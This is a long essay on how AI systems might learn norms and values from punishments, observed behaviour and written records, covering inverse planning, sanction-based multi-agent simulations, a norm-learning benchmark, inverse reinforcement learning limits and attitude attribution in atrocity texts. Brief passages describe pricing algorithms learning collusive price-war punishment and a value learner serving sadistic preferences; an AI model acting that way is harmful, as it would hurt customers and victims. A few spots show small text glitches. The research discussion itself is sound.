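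Participants' judgments of the authority depended on what they already believed about the act. If they believed it was wrong, they rated an authority who punished it 2.22 points higher on justice than one who did not. If they believed it was harmless, they rated the authority who punished it about 1.5 points lower. They also saw punishment of a harmless act as a sign of bias against the target, and failure to punish a serious wrong as a sign of favouritism.

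The second study, with 535 participants, varied the relationship between authority and target. When participants had no other information, they learned more about the act from an unexpected response, such as punishment by the target's ally or leniency by a competitor, than from an expected one. This is a useful rule for a machine. The killers in Kaunas were deeply hostile to their victims, so their violence was very poor evidence that the victims had done anything wrong.

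In the third study, 361 participants learned whether punishing would hurt or benefit the authority. Authorities who acted against their own interest seemed less selfish and more concerned with justice. Authorities who responded unjustly seemed more selfish whatever they stood to gain, an effect that the model didn't capture.

To test whether a simpler model could do as well, Radkani and colleagues compared theirs with regressions that predicted each belief separately, either from the harm to the target alone or from that harm plus the authority's own gain or loss. They fitted all the models to the first study, then used them to predict how beliefs changed in the second and third. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured changes, where 1 is perfect.

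| Belief about | Inverse planning | Harm alone | Harm plus authority's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the act | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Authority's concern for justice | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Authority's bias | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Authority's selfishness | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

The largest gap is for justice, which makes sense, since nobody can tell from severity alone whether a punishment is just. These are correlations with group averages, so they don't show that each participant reasoned this way. The participants were all English-speaking adults in the United States, judging strangers in fictional places.

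### Why more punishments may not settle the matter

People can take a punishment as evidence about the act or about the punisher, so those who start with different beliefs may still disagree after seeing the same punishments. In a fourth study, participants saw an authority harshly punish daxing on four consecutive days. One group started out believing that daxing was wrong, and another was unsure about daxing but believed that the authority was just. By the end, these two groups largely agreed about both daxing and the authority. A third group started out believing that daxing was harmless. After the four punishments, it still differed from the first group by 2.0 points on how wrong daxing was. The two groups had also come to differ by 1.7 points on whether the authority was just, though neither had started with a firm view on that.

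The made-up case gives the same pattern. After four harsh punishments, the observer who thought the act wrong is 74% confident that the authority is fair, while the sceptic, who thought it harmless, is only 24% confident. After twenty, even the sceptic is 97% confident that the act is wrong and 97% confident that the authority is fair. This happens because the example's hostile authority punishes harshly only 59% of the time, so an unbroken run of harsh punishments looks more like the work of a fair authority facing a serious wrong. A learner that doesn't consider the possibility of a more hostile authority will mistake consistent persecution for justice. If hostile authorities were twice as biased (b = −1), they would punish harshly just as often as that fair authority, and no number of punishments would raise the sceptic's confidence that the act is wrong above about 18%.

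Punishment did not fully backfire in any of these studies by convincing people that the act was morally right. Radkani and colleagues point out that their model would predict such a reversal only if observers thought an authority might gain specifically by repressing right actions. Many people think that about real governments, and for them a dissident's imprisonment can count in the dissident's favour. There is some evidence of a partial reversal outside the laboratory. In an earlier paper also called *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani and Saxe (2023) describe research by Depoorter and Vanneste on sharing music files. Young adults who had never shared files judged it more unethical when they learned about a more severe sanction, while those who had shared files judged it less unethical when the proposed sanction was more severe.

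Developers have to choose a machine's starting beliefs. In the first study, participants who scored higher on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which measures deference to authority and the desire to punish people who break norms, rated the authority as more just and the act as more wrong before any punishment took place. These differences persisted after a harsh punishment of a somewhat wrong act. A developer who copies the average person's priors will also build in that person's trust in authority. Starting from an even split instead would be far too generous to some governments and too suspicious of others.

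### A price, a message or a preference

All of this assumes that the learner treats a punishment as information about the act. It could instead treat the punishment as a loss to weigh against the act's benefits. In standard reinforcement learning, an agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, and a penalty is just negative reward. If a city fines a delivery robot trained this way for blocking the pavement, the robot will keep blocking it whenever the time saved is worth more than the fine or nobody is there to impose one.

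People seem to treat punishment as a form of communication. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expected harmless punishments to work as well as harmful ones if they communicated something, and sometimes preferred the harmless ones. People also readily looked for a punishment's message, and expected the target to learn more when the message was easy to infer. These results concern what people expect of punishment, so they are weaker evidence about how well it works. But they fit an older philosophical idea, which Joel Feinberg called the expressive function of punishment. On this view, a fine differs from a tax of the same amount because a court uses the fine to express disapproval.

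A robot that took the fine as a message would revise its estimate of how bad it is to block a pavement, and would presumably stop doing it on empty streets too. It can learn real norms this way, but it is also open to propaganda, because some messages are false. If it were fined for helping dissidents, it might conclude that dissidents are wicked, whereas a robot that treats fines as prices would learn only that helping them is expensive. A robot that reads punishments as messages therefore needs something like the inverse-planning model to decide which ones to believe.

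Another option is to learn what the punisher prefers. Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2024), in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning*, studied this with the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. Rejection leaves both with nothing, so punishing the proposer costs the punisher money. Most people reject a split that gives them too little, but few reject one that gives them too much.

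In the first experiment, 200 people accepted or rejected offers on behalf of a "Teacher", and after each choice learned what the Teacher would have wanted. Half had a Teacher who usually rejected unfair offers, whichever side they favoured. When these participants later played for themselves, they rejected more of the offers that unfairly favoured them than they had before.

Zhang and colleagues compared two accounts of the learning. In simple reinforcement learning, a participant learns separately for each offer whether accepting or rejecting goes down well. In the preference account, the participant estimates two numbers for the Teacher, "envy" (dislike of getting less than the other player) and "guilt" (dislike of getting more). They took these from an economic model of inequality aversion, in which accepting an offer is worth

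own share − envy × (amount by which the other gets more) − guilt × (amount by which the other gets less).

Suppose that the Teacher turns down 70 cents because the proposer would keep only 30. Since rejecting is worth 0, the formula implies that the Teacher's guilt is above 70/40 = 1.75. Anyone with that much guilt would also turn down 90 cents when the proposer would keep 10, because even at a guilt of 1.75, accepting would be worth 90 − 1.75 × 80 = −50. The learner can therefore predict the Teacher's verdict on an offer it has never seen the Teacher judge, which a reinforcement learner with a separate entry for each offer can't do.

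The preference model fitted the participants' choices best, but a model with fixed preferences and no learning also beat every reinforcement model. Part of the preference model's advantage must therefore come from assuming that people care about inequality. The second experiment was a better test because it withheld feedback on the most extreme offers. Participants whose Teacher disliked both kinds of inequality still learned to reject 90:10 splits in the Teacher's favour. This tendency was weaker and not quite statistically significant when their own money was at stake.

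The Teacher in these experiments had no name, history or credentials, yet participants moved toward the Teacher's view, whatever it was. Those whose Teacher was happy to accept unfairly large shares came to rate such shares as fairer than they had before. A machine that infers and adopts a punisher's preferences would have the same weakness, because inferring preferences accurately doesn't provide a reason to share them.

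### Agents that learn rules from sanctions

Researchers have also studied sanctions in simulated societies where every member is a learning program. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) built a small world with 24 colours of berry. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one colour was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, the berries it ate were worth only 1 point each. The delay made it very hard for agents to work out which berry had caused the drop.

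In some versions, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. The environment gave any agent that broke the taboo a mark the others could see. Any agent could punish another by firing a beam at it. The punisher lost 20 points and the target lost 35. If the target was marked, the punisher also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. A further version added a "silly rule", a taboo on a harmless berry.

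The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry only when there was a taboo against it, although nothing in their training explained what was wrong with the berry. Human customs can work like this too. Köster and colleagues mention that some Latin American groups traditionally add ash to maize while cooking it. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which helps prevent pellagra, a dangerous disease, but the cooks generally can't explain why they add it. A learner that ignored every rule it couldn't justify would lose this sort of knowledge.

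Surprisingly, the silly rule helped. Agents with two taboos got more practice at punishing and complying, and they ate fewer poisonous berries than agents with only the useful taboo. They earned more in total only in the middle stages of training, perhaps because punishing reduced their earnings and the silly rule had no direct benefit to offset that. The more important point for judging what the agents learned is that they could distinguish the two rules only by working out the effects of the poison for themselves, since eating either berry led to a mark and a beam.

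Programmers supplied the rules in that study, but the agents in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) had to develop their own. Each agent could see all the sanctions in its group and used them to train a classifier that predicted whether the group would disapprove of what another agent was doing. The agent received a bonus for punishing when its classifier predicted disapproval and a penalty, usually twice as large, for punishing when it didn't.

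In one of the test worlds, which again involved berries, the berries grew faster if most of them were the same colour, so the group did best to agree on one. Half of the agents got double reward from red berries and half from green. With the classifier, groups were more likely to settle on a single colour and earned more on average. But some settled on blue, which none of the agents preferred. If a few agents happened to plant blue early on and punish those who didn't help, the classifiers learned that pattern and the bonuses reinforced it.

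The classifier counted every beam as disapproval, but agents also fired beams to drive rivals away from berries, so muggings and punishments got the same label. It also counted every decision not to fire as approval. By that convention, the people in Kaunas who turned away from the killings without intervening would be recorded as approving of them. Vinitsky and colleagues say that behaviour in their simulation does "not have any objective normative status" and that a transgression is whatever the group has punished before. That is a reasonable way to study how norms arise, but it gives the agents no means of discovering that a norm is bad.

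Both studies trained small neural networks from scratch. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) instead tested whether language models, which have already learned a great deal about human customs, can pick up an unfamiliar norm. A newcomer enters a simulated café, shop or cinema that has one hidden rule, such as a ban on a certain door or a required shape for the queue. There are 50 such rules, deliberately arbitrary so that a model can't rely on norms it has already learned. Anyone who breaks the rule gets a red X that everybody can see. After 200 steps, the newcomer has to complete new tasks without breaking the rule.

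Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding 55.3% of the time, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 44.0%. When GPT-5.6 Sol was told the rule, it succeeded 90.7% of the time, so the difficulty is mainly in learning the rule. Humans scored 88%, though this counts only the best performance on each rule.

The models learned mostly from their own punishments, less from seeing others punished, and hardly anything from seeing others act without punishment. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another social group. It watched other agents make 173 such moves unpunished and kept the belief until it was punished itself. Most of the human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on that and their own experience. Li and colleagues also trained a small model on related tasks, which raised its success on new rules from 0% to 13.7% but barely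 improved its learning from other agents' behaviour. This is a serious limitation for learning about grave wrongs, because a machine should not have to kill and be punished to learn that killing is forbidden.

### When the rule is arbitrary or vicious

Even a perfect score on this test would show only that a machine can discover what a community enforces. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) cites a 1992 result by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson that punishment can stabilise nearly any behaviour in a group, whatever its other consequences. Which behaviour a group settles on can be an accident of history, so Anagnou and Salge include in their definition of a norm that similar communities in similar conditions could have settled on a different one.

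Their definition suggests that a machine could spot arbitrary rules by comparing communities. One of their examples is sharecropping, in which a labourer pays a landowner with part of the harvest. In survey data from more than 300 Indian villages, nearly everyone within a village used the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil, rainfall and landholdings. A learner trained on only one village might infer that that village's split of the harvest was the right one, but with data from many villages it would have good reason to treat the exact split as a local custom, while still predicting trouble if it broke the custom.

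Comparison helps much less with vicious rules. Groups in many places have persecuted minorities, so a cruel rule can be common. And the people who sanction may all share an interest that conflicts with everyone else's. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Calvano and colleagues (2020) in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish any price cut with a temporary price war. Only sellers can start a price war, so a machine that learned right and wrong from the sanctions in that market would learn that offering customers a lower price is wrong, even though the customers would disagree.

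Suppose a government punishes anyone who shelters the people it is persecuting. An agent like those of Vinitsky and colleagues would learn to classify sheltering as disapproved behaviour. It would also earn a bonus for punishing people who did it, so its mistake would do more damage than a false belief alone. An inverse planner could do better if it took seriously the possibility that the government was hostile. It could check whether the authority punishes its own allies for the same act, whether it profits from the punishments, and whether the targets did anything at all. The punishment in Pakdasht followed twenty murders, whereas the killers in Kaunas picked the men for being Jewish, not for anything they had done.

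A government can also manufacture some of this evidence by holding trials, publishing confessions and publicly punishing an occasional ally. Radkani and colleagues note that strategic authorities may choose punishments to appear impartial or just, and suggest extending the model to authorities who plan around what observers will infer. A machine that learned only from public punishments would judge the authority on evidence the authority had selected, and would rarely receive accounts from the people punished.

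## Why behaviour alone does not settle what people value

Inverse planning can infer a motive from a punishment because it starts with an assumption about how authorities choose. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) extends the idea to behaviour in general by estimating a reward function from a record of what someone did. It too needs an assumption about how people turn their aims into actions. Without one, a machine could not tell whether people loved or hated what they did, even if it observed them all their lives.

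### From actions to a reward function

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace IRL to a paper that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000. The inputs are a list of situations, the actions available in each, a model of how actions change the situation, a discount factor β that makes later rewards count for less, and a record of what the person did. The output is a reward function. A common version works like this:

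1. Describe outcomes by their features, such as a drive's length and scenery, and guess how much the person cares about each.
2. Compute how someone who cared that much would behave, usually with a softmax rule.
3. Compare this prediction with the record. If the person's drives were more scenic than predicted, raise the weight on scenery.
4. Repeat until the predicted features match the real ones.

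In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

A program that only copied drivers could drive no better than they do. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to make AI safe, describes the larger hope of learning "what humans care about" well enough that a machine could achieve it better than people can. To do that, the machine has to know which human actions are mistakes.

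That is why the second step needs an assumption. A program that assumed perfect play would infer that a chess beginner who lost had wanted to lose. The softmax rule allows for random slips, but people also make the same mistakes repeatedly, and a program that treats those mistakes as random will wrongly infer that they reflect preferences. Rawat and Rust found relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality.

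Some ambiguity would remain even if people were perfectly competent. Take any function h that gives each situation a number. The reward function

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (expected h of the next situation) − h(s)

leads to the same behaviour as r, where s is the situation and a is the action. It is like paying someone a bonus for reaching a situation and charging it back with interest when they leave. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that a competent person's behaviour fixes the reward up to a term of this kind, and no further. This can cause trouble, because r and r′ may predict different behaviour once the environment changes.

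Experiments can remove most of this ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that watching an agent in two sufficiently different environments determines the agent's reward up to a constant. For example, people might come to a square every Saturday, when there is both a market and a hanging. If the town moves the market to Sunday and the same people still come on Saturday, they probably weren't coming for the market.

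### One crowd, three explanations

Now suppose that the machine has watched these spectators for so long that it can predict what each of them would do in any situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, start from this ideal position and prove that it isn't enough. They divide a person into a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns the reward function into a policy π, a rule for what to do in each situation. A pair fits the person if p(R) = π. At least three pairs fit a regular spectator:

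| Explanation | Reward for attending | Reward for staying home | How the spectator chooses | What would serve the spectator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, likes hangings | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | More hangings |
| Always fails, hates hangings | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | No hangings |
| No preferences | 0 | 0 | Attends by reflex | Nothing in particular |

The second pair fits because its two minus signs cancel. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The reflex planner ignores the reward function, which is all Armstrong and Mindermann need to prove their first theorem, that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the behaviour. The machine therefore can't use behaviour alone to rule out that the spectator wants only to abolish hanging.

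Moving the market doesn't help this time, because each pair reproduces the spectator's behaviour in every situation. An interview doesn't help by itself either, since answering questions is also behaviour, and a reflex or a systematic failure could produce the answers. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof of how much this limits a machine. Suppose two possible worlds produce the same records but require different actions. A method that uses only the records behaves identically in both, so its chances of being right in each add up to at most one, and in at least one world it errs at least half the time. The machine could distinguish the worlds using reliable statements of preference, but it would need some reason to consider them reliable.

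This sort of ambiguity is often harmless in science, but it matters a great deal for preferences. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, points out that if two theories will always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use. A machine designed to help the spectators, however, must determine whether to arrange hangings or prevent them.

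### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

The second explanation sounds absurd, but telling the machine to prefer simple explanations may not lead it to a sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description. Any pair that fits the spectator has to contain enough information to reproduce the spectator's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the policy. The reflex pair is barely longer than the policy, because it is just the policy with a reward of zero attached. Another very short pair gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and has a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, which implies that nobody ever makes a mistake.

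The paper's claims differ in how firmly it establishes them:

- It proves outright that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner.
- It proves that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest possible, and that reversing both signs barely changes a pair's length. Both proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which a few basic operations are short to write.
- It conjectures, but doesn't prove, that the pair most people would consider sensible is much longer than the degenerate ones.

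The assumption about the language is hard to avoid, since somebody could invent a language in which "0" stands for the right answer. The word "barely" also matters, because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of length. If reversing the signs adds ten bits, the reversed pair starts out about a thousand times less likely. The proof therefore doesn't show that a simplicity prior would make a spectator who loves hangings as likely as one who hates them. But even if the sensible pair were more likely than its opposite, the reflex pair could still be more likely than both, depending on the conjecture.

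I̶n̶ 

support of the conjecture, Armstrong and Mindermann point out how much detail a sensible account of someone's irrationality would need. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need a number for each such bias. Judgments about what counts as rational also vary between cultures, and people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. The conjecture seems likely to me​asure up, but these are arguments and not a proof.

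The paper does not show that values are unknowable. People judge each other's preferences all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not get from observation alone. One such assumption might be that people who scream and pull away from a fire don't like being burned.

### What later results add

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier proofs that an incorrect model of behaviour almost always leads to an incorrect reward function, and that in some settings a tiny error in the model can produce an enormous error in the reward. The paper's own method avoids choosing a model by training a program on behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it learns to predict the rewards from the behaviour. This works even for very clumsy behaviour, provided that the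 new behaviour is of the same kind as the training data. Like the taxi experiment, though, the method needs known rewards, and nobody has these for hangings.

Another option is to assume a limit on how badly people choose. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) sets a limit for each person and keeps every reward function under which that person's behaviour stays within that limit. A strict enough limit would exclude the spectator who always does the worst thing, but not, by itself, the spectator with no preferences, because no action is a mistake if every outcome is worth zero.

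Asking people to compare two options doesn't avoid the problem. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models such choices as

log-odds of choosing A = default + attention × (value of A − value of B),

where the default is a tendency to pick A whatever it is worth. Suppose 73% of people in a survey choose hanging over prison, which is log-odds of about 1. With attention set to 1, this fits people who value hanging more by 1 and have no default. It fits equally well if they value hanging less by 1 but have a default of 2 in its favour, perhaps because it came first on the form. More answers to the same survey would never separate these explanations.

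Chat assistants learn from comparisons like these. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the training can produce useful behaviour even though the data only partly determine the reward. That seems right, and it explains how people have built good assistants despite these results. But a reward that works well for ordinary requests could still be wrong about hangings. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) holds that nobody will realistically eliminate the ambiguity or the modelling errors, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

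### Would a machine learn to be evil?

Stuart Russell's proposal for safe AI relies heavily on human behaviour. *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil* lists its three principles. The machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The reader who started the thread objected that such a machine would learn people's vices too.

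Taken strictly, "ultimate" is too strong, because behaviour is informative only when combined with assumptions that it doesn't supply. The reader reached a similar view by arguing that if law and ethics limit what a machine learns from behaviour, then behaviour is only one source among several. A machine with sensible assumptions could still learn a great deal from behaviour, and there are some good replies to the objection.

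Bad acts are usually means to ordinary ends. A burglar typically wants money, and a machine that inferred this could help the burglar earn some instead. Serving the underlying goal in this way would work for most lying and stealing, but it fails when the harm is itself the end, as it is for someone who goes to hangings to enjoy the suffering.

Learning a preference also differs from adopting it. Soares (2015) observes in *The Value Learning Problem* that people can understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction without coming to abhor contraceptives. This difference is less reassuring if a machine follows Russell's first principle and aims to realise human preferences. It then has a reason to provide hangings for people who enjoy them, even though it doesn't enjoy them itself.

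A third reply in the thread is that people have preferences about their own preferences. An addict may want a drug and also want to stop wanting it, and a spectator may be ashamed of enjoying a hanging. A machine could give more weight to the preferences that people endorse on reflection. It would then give less weight to the ashamed spectator's enjoyment, but not to the desires of a committed persecutor who is proud of them.

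Sadistic preferences are therefore the strongest remaining part of the objection. Suppose 3,000 spectators each gain 1 from a hanging and the condemned man loses 1,000. A machine that simply added these up would go ahead with the hanging. A designer could refuse to count pleasure in other people's suffering, or set limits on what a majority may do to one person. Either rule might be justified, but the machine couldn't learn it just by finding out what the spectators want, because the rule is about what to do with their preferences.

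The other question that remains is whose preferences count. Soares asks whether a system could serve all of humanity, and possibly all sapient life, instead of only its operators. Even a designer who wanted to count everyone equally would have more evidence about some people's preferences than about others'. The onlookers in Kaunas could stay, leave or climb on a chair for a better view, and each choice revealed something about them, but the men in the yard had almost no choices left that could show what they valued.

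### Assumptions about human psychology

One way to supply the missing assumptions is to examine how people reason. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, from her cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, although the rewards are exact opposites. A machine could tell the cases apart from the steps of her reasoning, provided that it knew what each step meant.

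Sotala (2016) proposes in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that human values are concepts people have come to associate with reward, which therefore carry a positive or negative feeling depending on context. To identify a person's values, a machine would first learn what the person finds rewarding, next map the feelings attached to the person's concepts, and then use that map to rank outcomes.

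This theory handles some cases that a theory based on choices alone gets wrong. In a test called "Less Is More", children get the treats from whichever tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the fuller tray even though they understand the rule, and a program that assumed they were choosing competently would infer that they want fewer treats. Sotala also relies on evidence that wanting and liking have distinct neural processes, so someone can feel drawn to a thing without enjoying it. The theory also distinguishes the three spectators in the square, since only the first has pleasant feelings about hangings.

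The machine would still have to measure those feelings, and inferring them from faces or words would again require assumptions. Sotala relies on intuition to give liking more weight than wanting, and acknowledges that the framework makes no new predictions yet and doesn't fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires. The definition also doesn't exclude sadism, since someone who takes real pleasure in hangings would count as valuing them.

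A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* suggested a different assumption a machine could make, that people may be wrong about anything except how they want their lives to go. The essay's author considers this better than most such assumptions but warns that it could be false. The commenter admitted to being almost certainly mistaken about how they want their own life to go.

### Inferring values from other values

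Even a machine with the right assumptions would see people react to only a small fraction of the things they care about. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalization problem. For example, most people have never had a chance to show what they think of a scorpion in their bedroom, yet he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, wouldn't want one there. He can infer this because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone values, such as health.

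De Font-Reaulx argues that many values depend on others in this way, and that a machine could use the connections. In his formula, the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every outcome x that o affects.

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is the expected value of x happening or not if o occurs, minus that expected value if o doesn't occur, using the person's own beliefs about the probabilities.

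Two regulars at the weekly hanging could value it equally for different reasons. In an example with invented numbers, one dislikes the sight (r = −5) but believes that each hanging cuts the chance of another murder from 30% to 10%. If a murder is worth −100 to her and its absence 0, the impact is (−100 × 0.1) − (−100 × 0.3) = 20, so she values the hanging at −5 + 20 = 15. The other thinks that hangings prevent nothing and simply enjoys them (r = 15). An IRL program that gave each hanging a reward of 15 would treat the two people as identical. But if both became convinced that hangings don't deter anyone, her value would fall to −5 and his would stay at 15. This makes the reply about means and ends precise, and a machine could test whether someone's value changes with their beliefs about deterrence.

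Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to this method. If every r changes sign, every V changes sign too, and a person who always chose the worst option by the new values would behave exactly as before. The machine therefore still has to start from an assumption such as "people dislike being ill". Moral judgments may also be less orderly than the formula suggests. Sotala describes research by Jonathan Haidt in which people condemned a story of consensual incest between adult siblings. They gave reasons, such as the risk of birth defects, that the story had already ruled out. If those reasons had produced the verdict, ruling them out should have weakened it.

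De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do about values that rest on false beliefs. If someone smokes only because they think it is harmless, should the machine help them smoke? The same question applies to anyone in Kaunas who approved of the killings only because they believed the victims were traitors. Correcting that belief would have changed their mind, but it would not have changed the mind of someone who wanted Jews dead. A machine could tell these two people apart only if it knew what each believed, and people reveal their beliefs mostly in words.

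## Telling endorsed events from condemned ones in written records

Von Bischoffshausen learned what the onlookers in the Kaunas yard believed, or at least what someone wanted him to believe, from a short conversation and not from their cheering. Testimony, letters, newspapers and court files preserve many such explanations. A machine that reads therefore has far more information than one that only listens, but it will also read what the killers and their admirers wrote.

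### Why counting doesn't work

People write about what is unusual, frightening or disputed. A single massacre can be the subject of many histories, memoirs and trial transcripts, while hardly anyone records that a neighbour returned a ladder. A machine that took frequent mention as a sign of endorsement would therefore rate massacres as far more acceptable than returning what one borrows.

Counting praise instead of mentions is a little better, but it fails in the cases that matter most. People who commit atrocities often celebrate them in print, and while they hold power they can stop anyone from publishing a reply. Reprinting makes this worse. If two hundred newspapers carry the same editorial praising a killing, a program that counts documents will count one writer's approval two hundred times.

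### One massacre, several voices

What text adds to raw behaviour is commentary. A narrator can describe an event, describe how people reacted to it, and then judge the reaction. Victims, courts and later generations can add judgments of their own, sometimes in the same paragraph. Here is an invented example:

> On the morning of the fair, militiamen herded the tenant farmers of Orlec into the tannery and butchered them. The crowd cheered. "A glorious day," the mayor wrote to his brother. "The town is clean at last." One woman begged the guards to let the children go, and her neighbours jeered at her. The newspaper praised the militia for dealing with the "thieves", though nobody had stolen anything. Eleven years later a court convicted the mayor of murder, and the town now reads out the names of the dead every spring.

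| Words | Whose attitude | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| "herded", "butchered" | Narrator | Condemns the killing |
| "cheered" | Crowd | Seems to approve of the killing |
| "glorious", "clean at last" | Mayor | Approves of the killing |
| "begged" | The woman | Opposes killing the children |
| "jeered" | Her neighbours | Disapprove of the woman |
| "praised" | Newspaper | Approves of the militia |
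| "thieves" | Newspaper | Condemns the victims |
| Quotation marks around "thieves" | Narrator | Doubts the newspaper |
| "Nobody had stolen anything" | Narrator | Rejects the excuse |
| "convicted", "murder" | Court | Condemns the mayor |
| "reads out the names" | Later townspeople | Honour the victims |

A program that only added up pleasant and unpleasant words would go wrong here. "Jeered" and "thieves" are both unpleasant words, but "jeered" is evidence that the neighbours supported the massacre, and "thieves" is part of the newspaper's case for the killing. The learner has to work out who holds each attitude and what it is about. That may be impossible with a recording of a crowd roaring in a square. In text, much of this information comes from quotation marks, the subjects of verbs and phrases like "wrote to his brother".

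The narrator never says that the massacre was wrong. Part of the condemnation is in the thick term "butchered", which an admirer of the militia would probably have avoided. "Nobody had stolen anything" contains no evaluative word, and readers will recognise it as condemnation only if they realise that theft was the militia's excuse.

An admirer might have written this instead:

> On the morning of the fair, the militia rounded up the thieves of Orlec and dealt with them. The crowd cheered, and the mayor called it a glorious day.

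In this version, the narrator, the mayor and the crowd all approve of the killing. A machine given only this version would have little basis for classifying Orlec as a condemned event. Given both versions, it could detect that the writers disagree about the theft as well as the killing, and it could look for other evidence that the theft happened. If there was no theft, the second version's main justification for the killing is false.

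Training a language model to predict the next word puts some pressure on it to learn these distinctions, even though nobody labels them. "Glorious" is a likely word in the mayor's letter and a very unlikely one from the narrator of the first account, so a model that lost track of who was speaking would predict the next word badly.

### Stories, comics and old news

Early attempts to learn values from text mostly used texts with a simple standpoint. For *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl and Harrison (2016) collected short stories from crowd workers about everyday errands, such as picking up a prescription. Their program merged the stories into a map of which events usually follow which, and rewarded an agent for following it. An agent rewarded only for getting the medicine quickly may learn to grab it and run. People in the stories wait in line and pay, so the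 map steers the agent toward doing the same.

This approach assumes that characters usually behave well, which is reasonable for stories about errands. But if the same program were given a hundred accounts of Orlec, it would learn that herding people into tanneries is normal behavior for militiamen.

Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *Learning Norms from Stories* by using *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic about two boys. Gallant behaves well and Goofus behaves badly in similar situations, so the boy's name labels the conduct. The comic's writers always condemn Goofus, and without irony, which makes their standpoint much easier to learn from than the Orlec narrator's.

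Most writing has no Goofus. The Moral Choice Machine, which Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues introduced in 2019, looked for values in ordinary text. It used a sentence encoder, a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that similar meanings get similar lists. For a question such as "Should I kill people?", it computed

score = similarity to "Yes, I should" − similarity to "No, I should not".

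Killing time scored higher than killing people, so the program wasn't just responding to the verb. But its scores were easy to skew. The score for harming people started low and rose as the researchers added compliments to the description of the people, presumably because the pleasant adjectives made the whole question more similar to a "yes".

The researchers also retrained the program on texts from different periods. When trained on news from the late 1980s and the 1990s, it scored marrying and becoming a good parent very highly. When trained on news from 2008 and 2009, it scored them somewhat lower and scored going to work or school higher. The scores reflected the views of each period's writers, and the program could not determine which period was right, if either was.

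The best-known warning about this is Norman, an image-captioning program that researchers at the MIT Media Lab presented in 2018. They trained it on captions from an online forum about death, then tested it on inkblots. Norman described a man being electrocuted where a standard program described birds on a branch. Its captions described deaths without endorsing them, so calling it a psychopath, as the researchers did, is a stretch. Norman shows that a program trained on a narrow set of texts will reproduce their subject matter, which is a different failure from learning that death is good.

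### What base models already distinguish

Current language models learn from a far wider range of writing. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for moral concepts in the activations of 14 of these models, which are the numbers a model computes on the way to its output. Seven were base models, and the other seven were the same models after training to follow instructions. The concepts came from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

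For each concern, the researchers gave a model roughly 200 one-sentence scenes of people violating it, such as a teenager laughing at a stranger who fumbles with groceries. They also gave it about 200 scenes of people breaking mere conventions. They recorded the activations at the end of every scene and computed

direction = average for the moral scenes − average for the convention scenes.

A new text's score for a concern is how far the model's activations for that text lie along the concern's direction. If the model has learned the concept of care, texts about care should score higher on the care direction than other texts.

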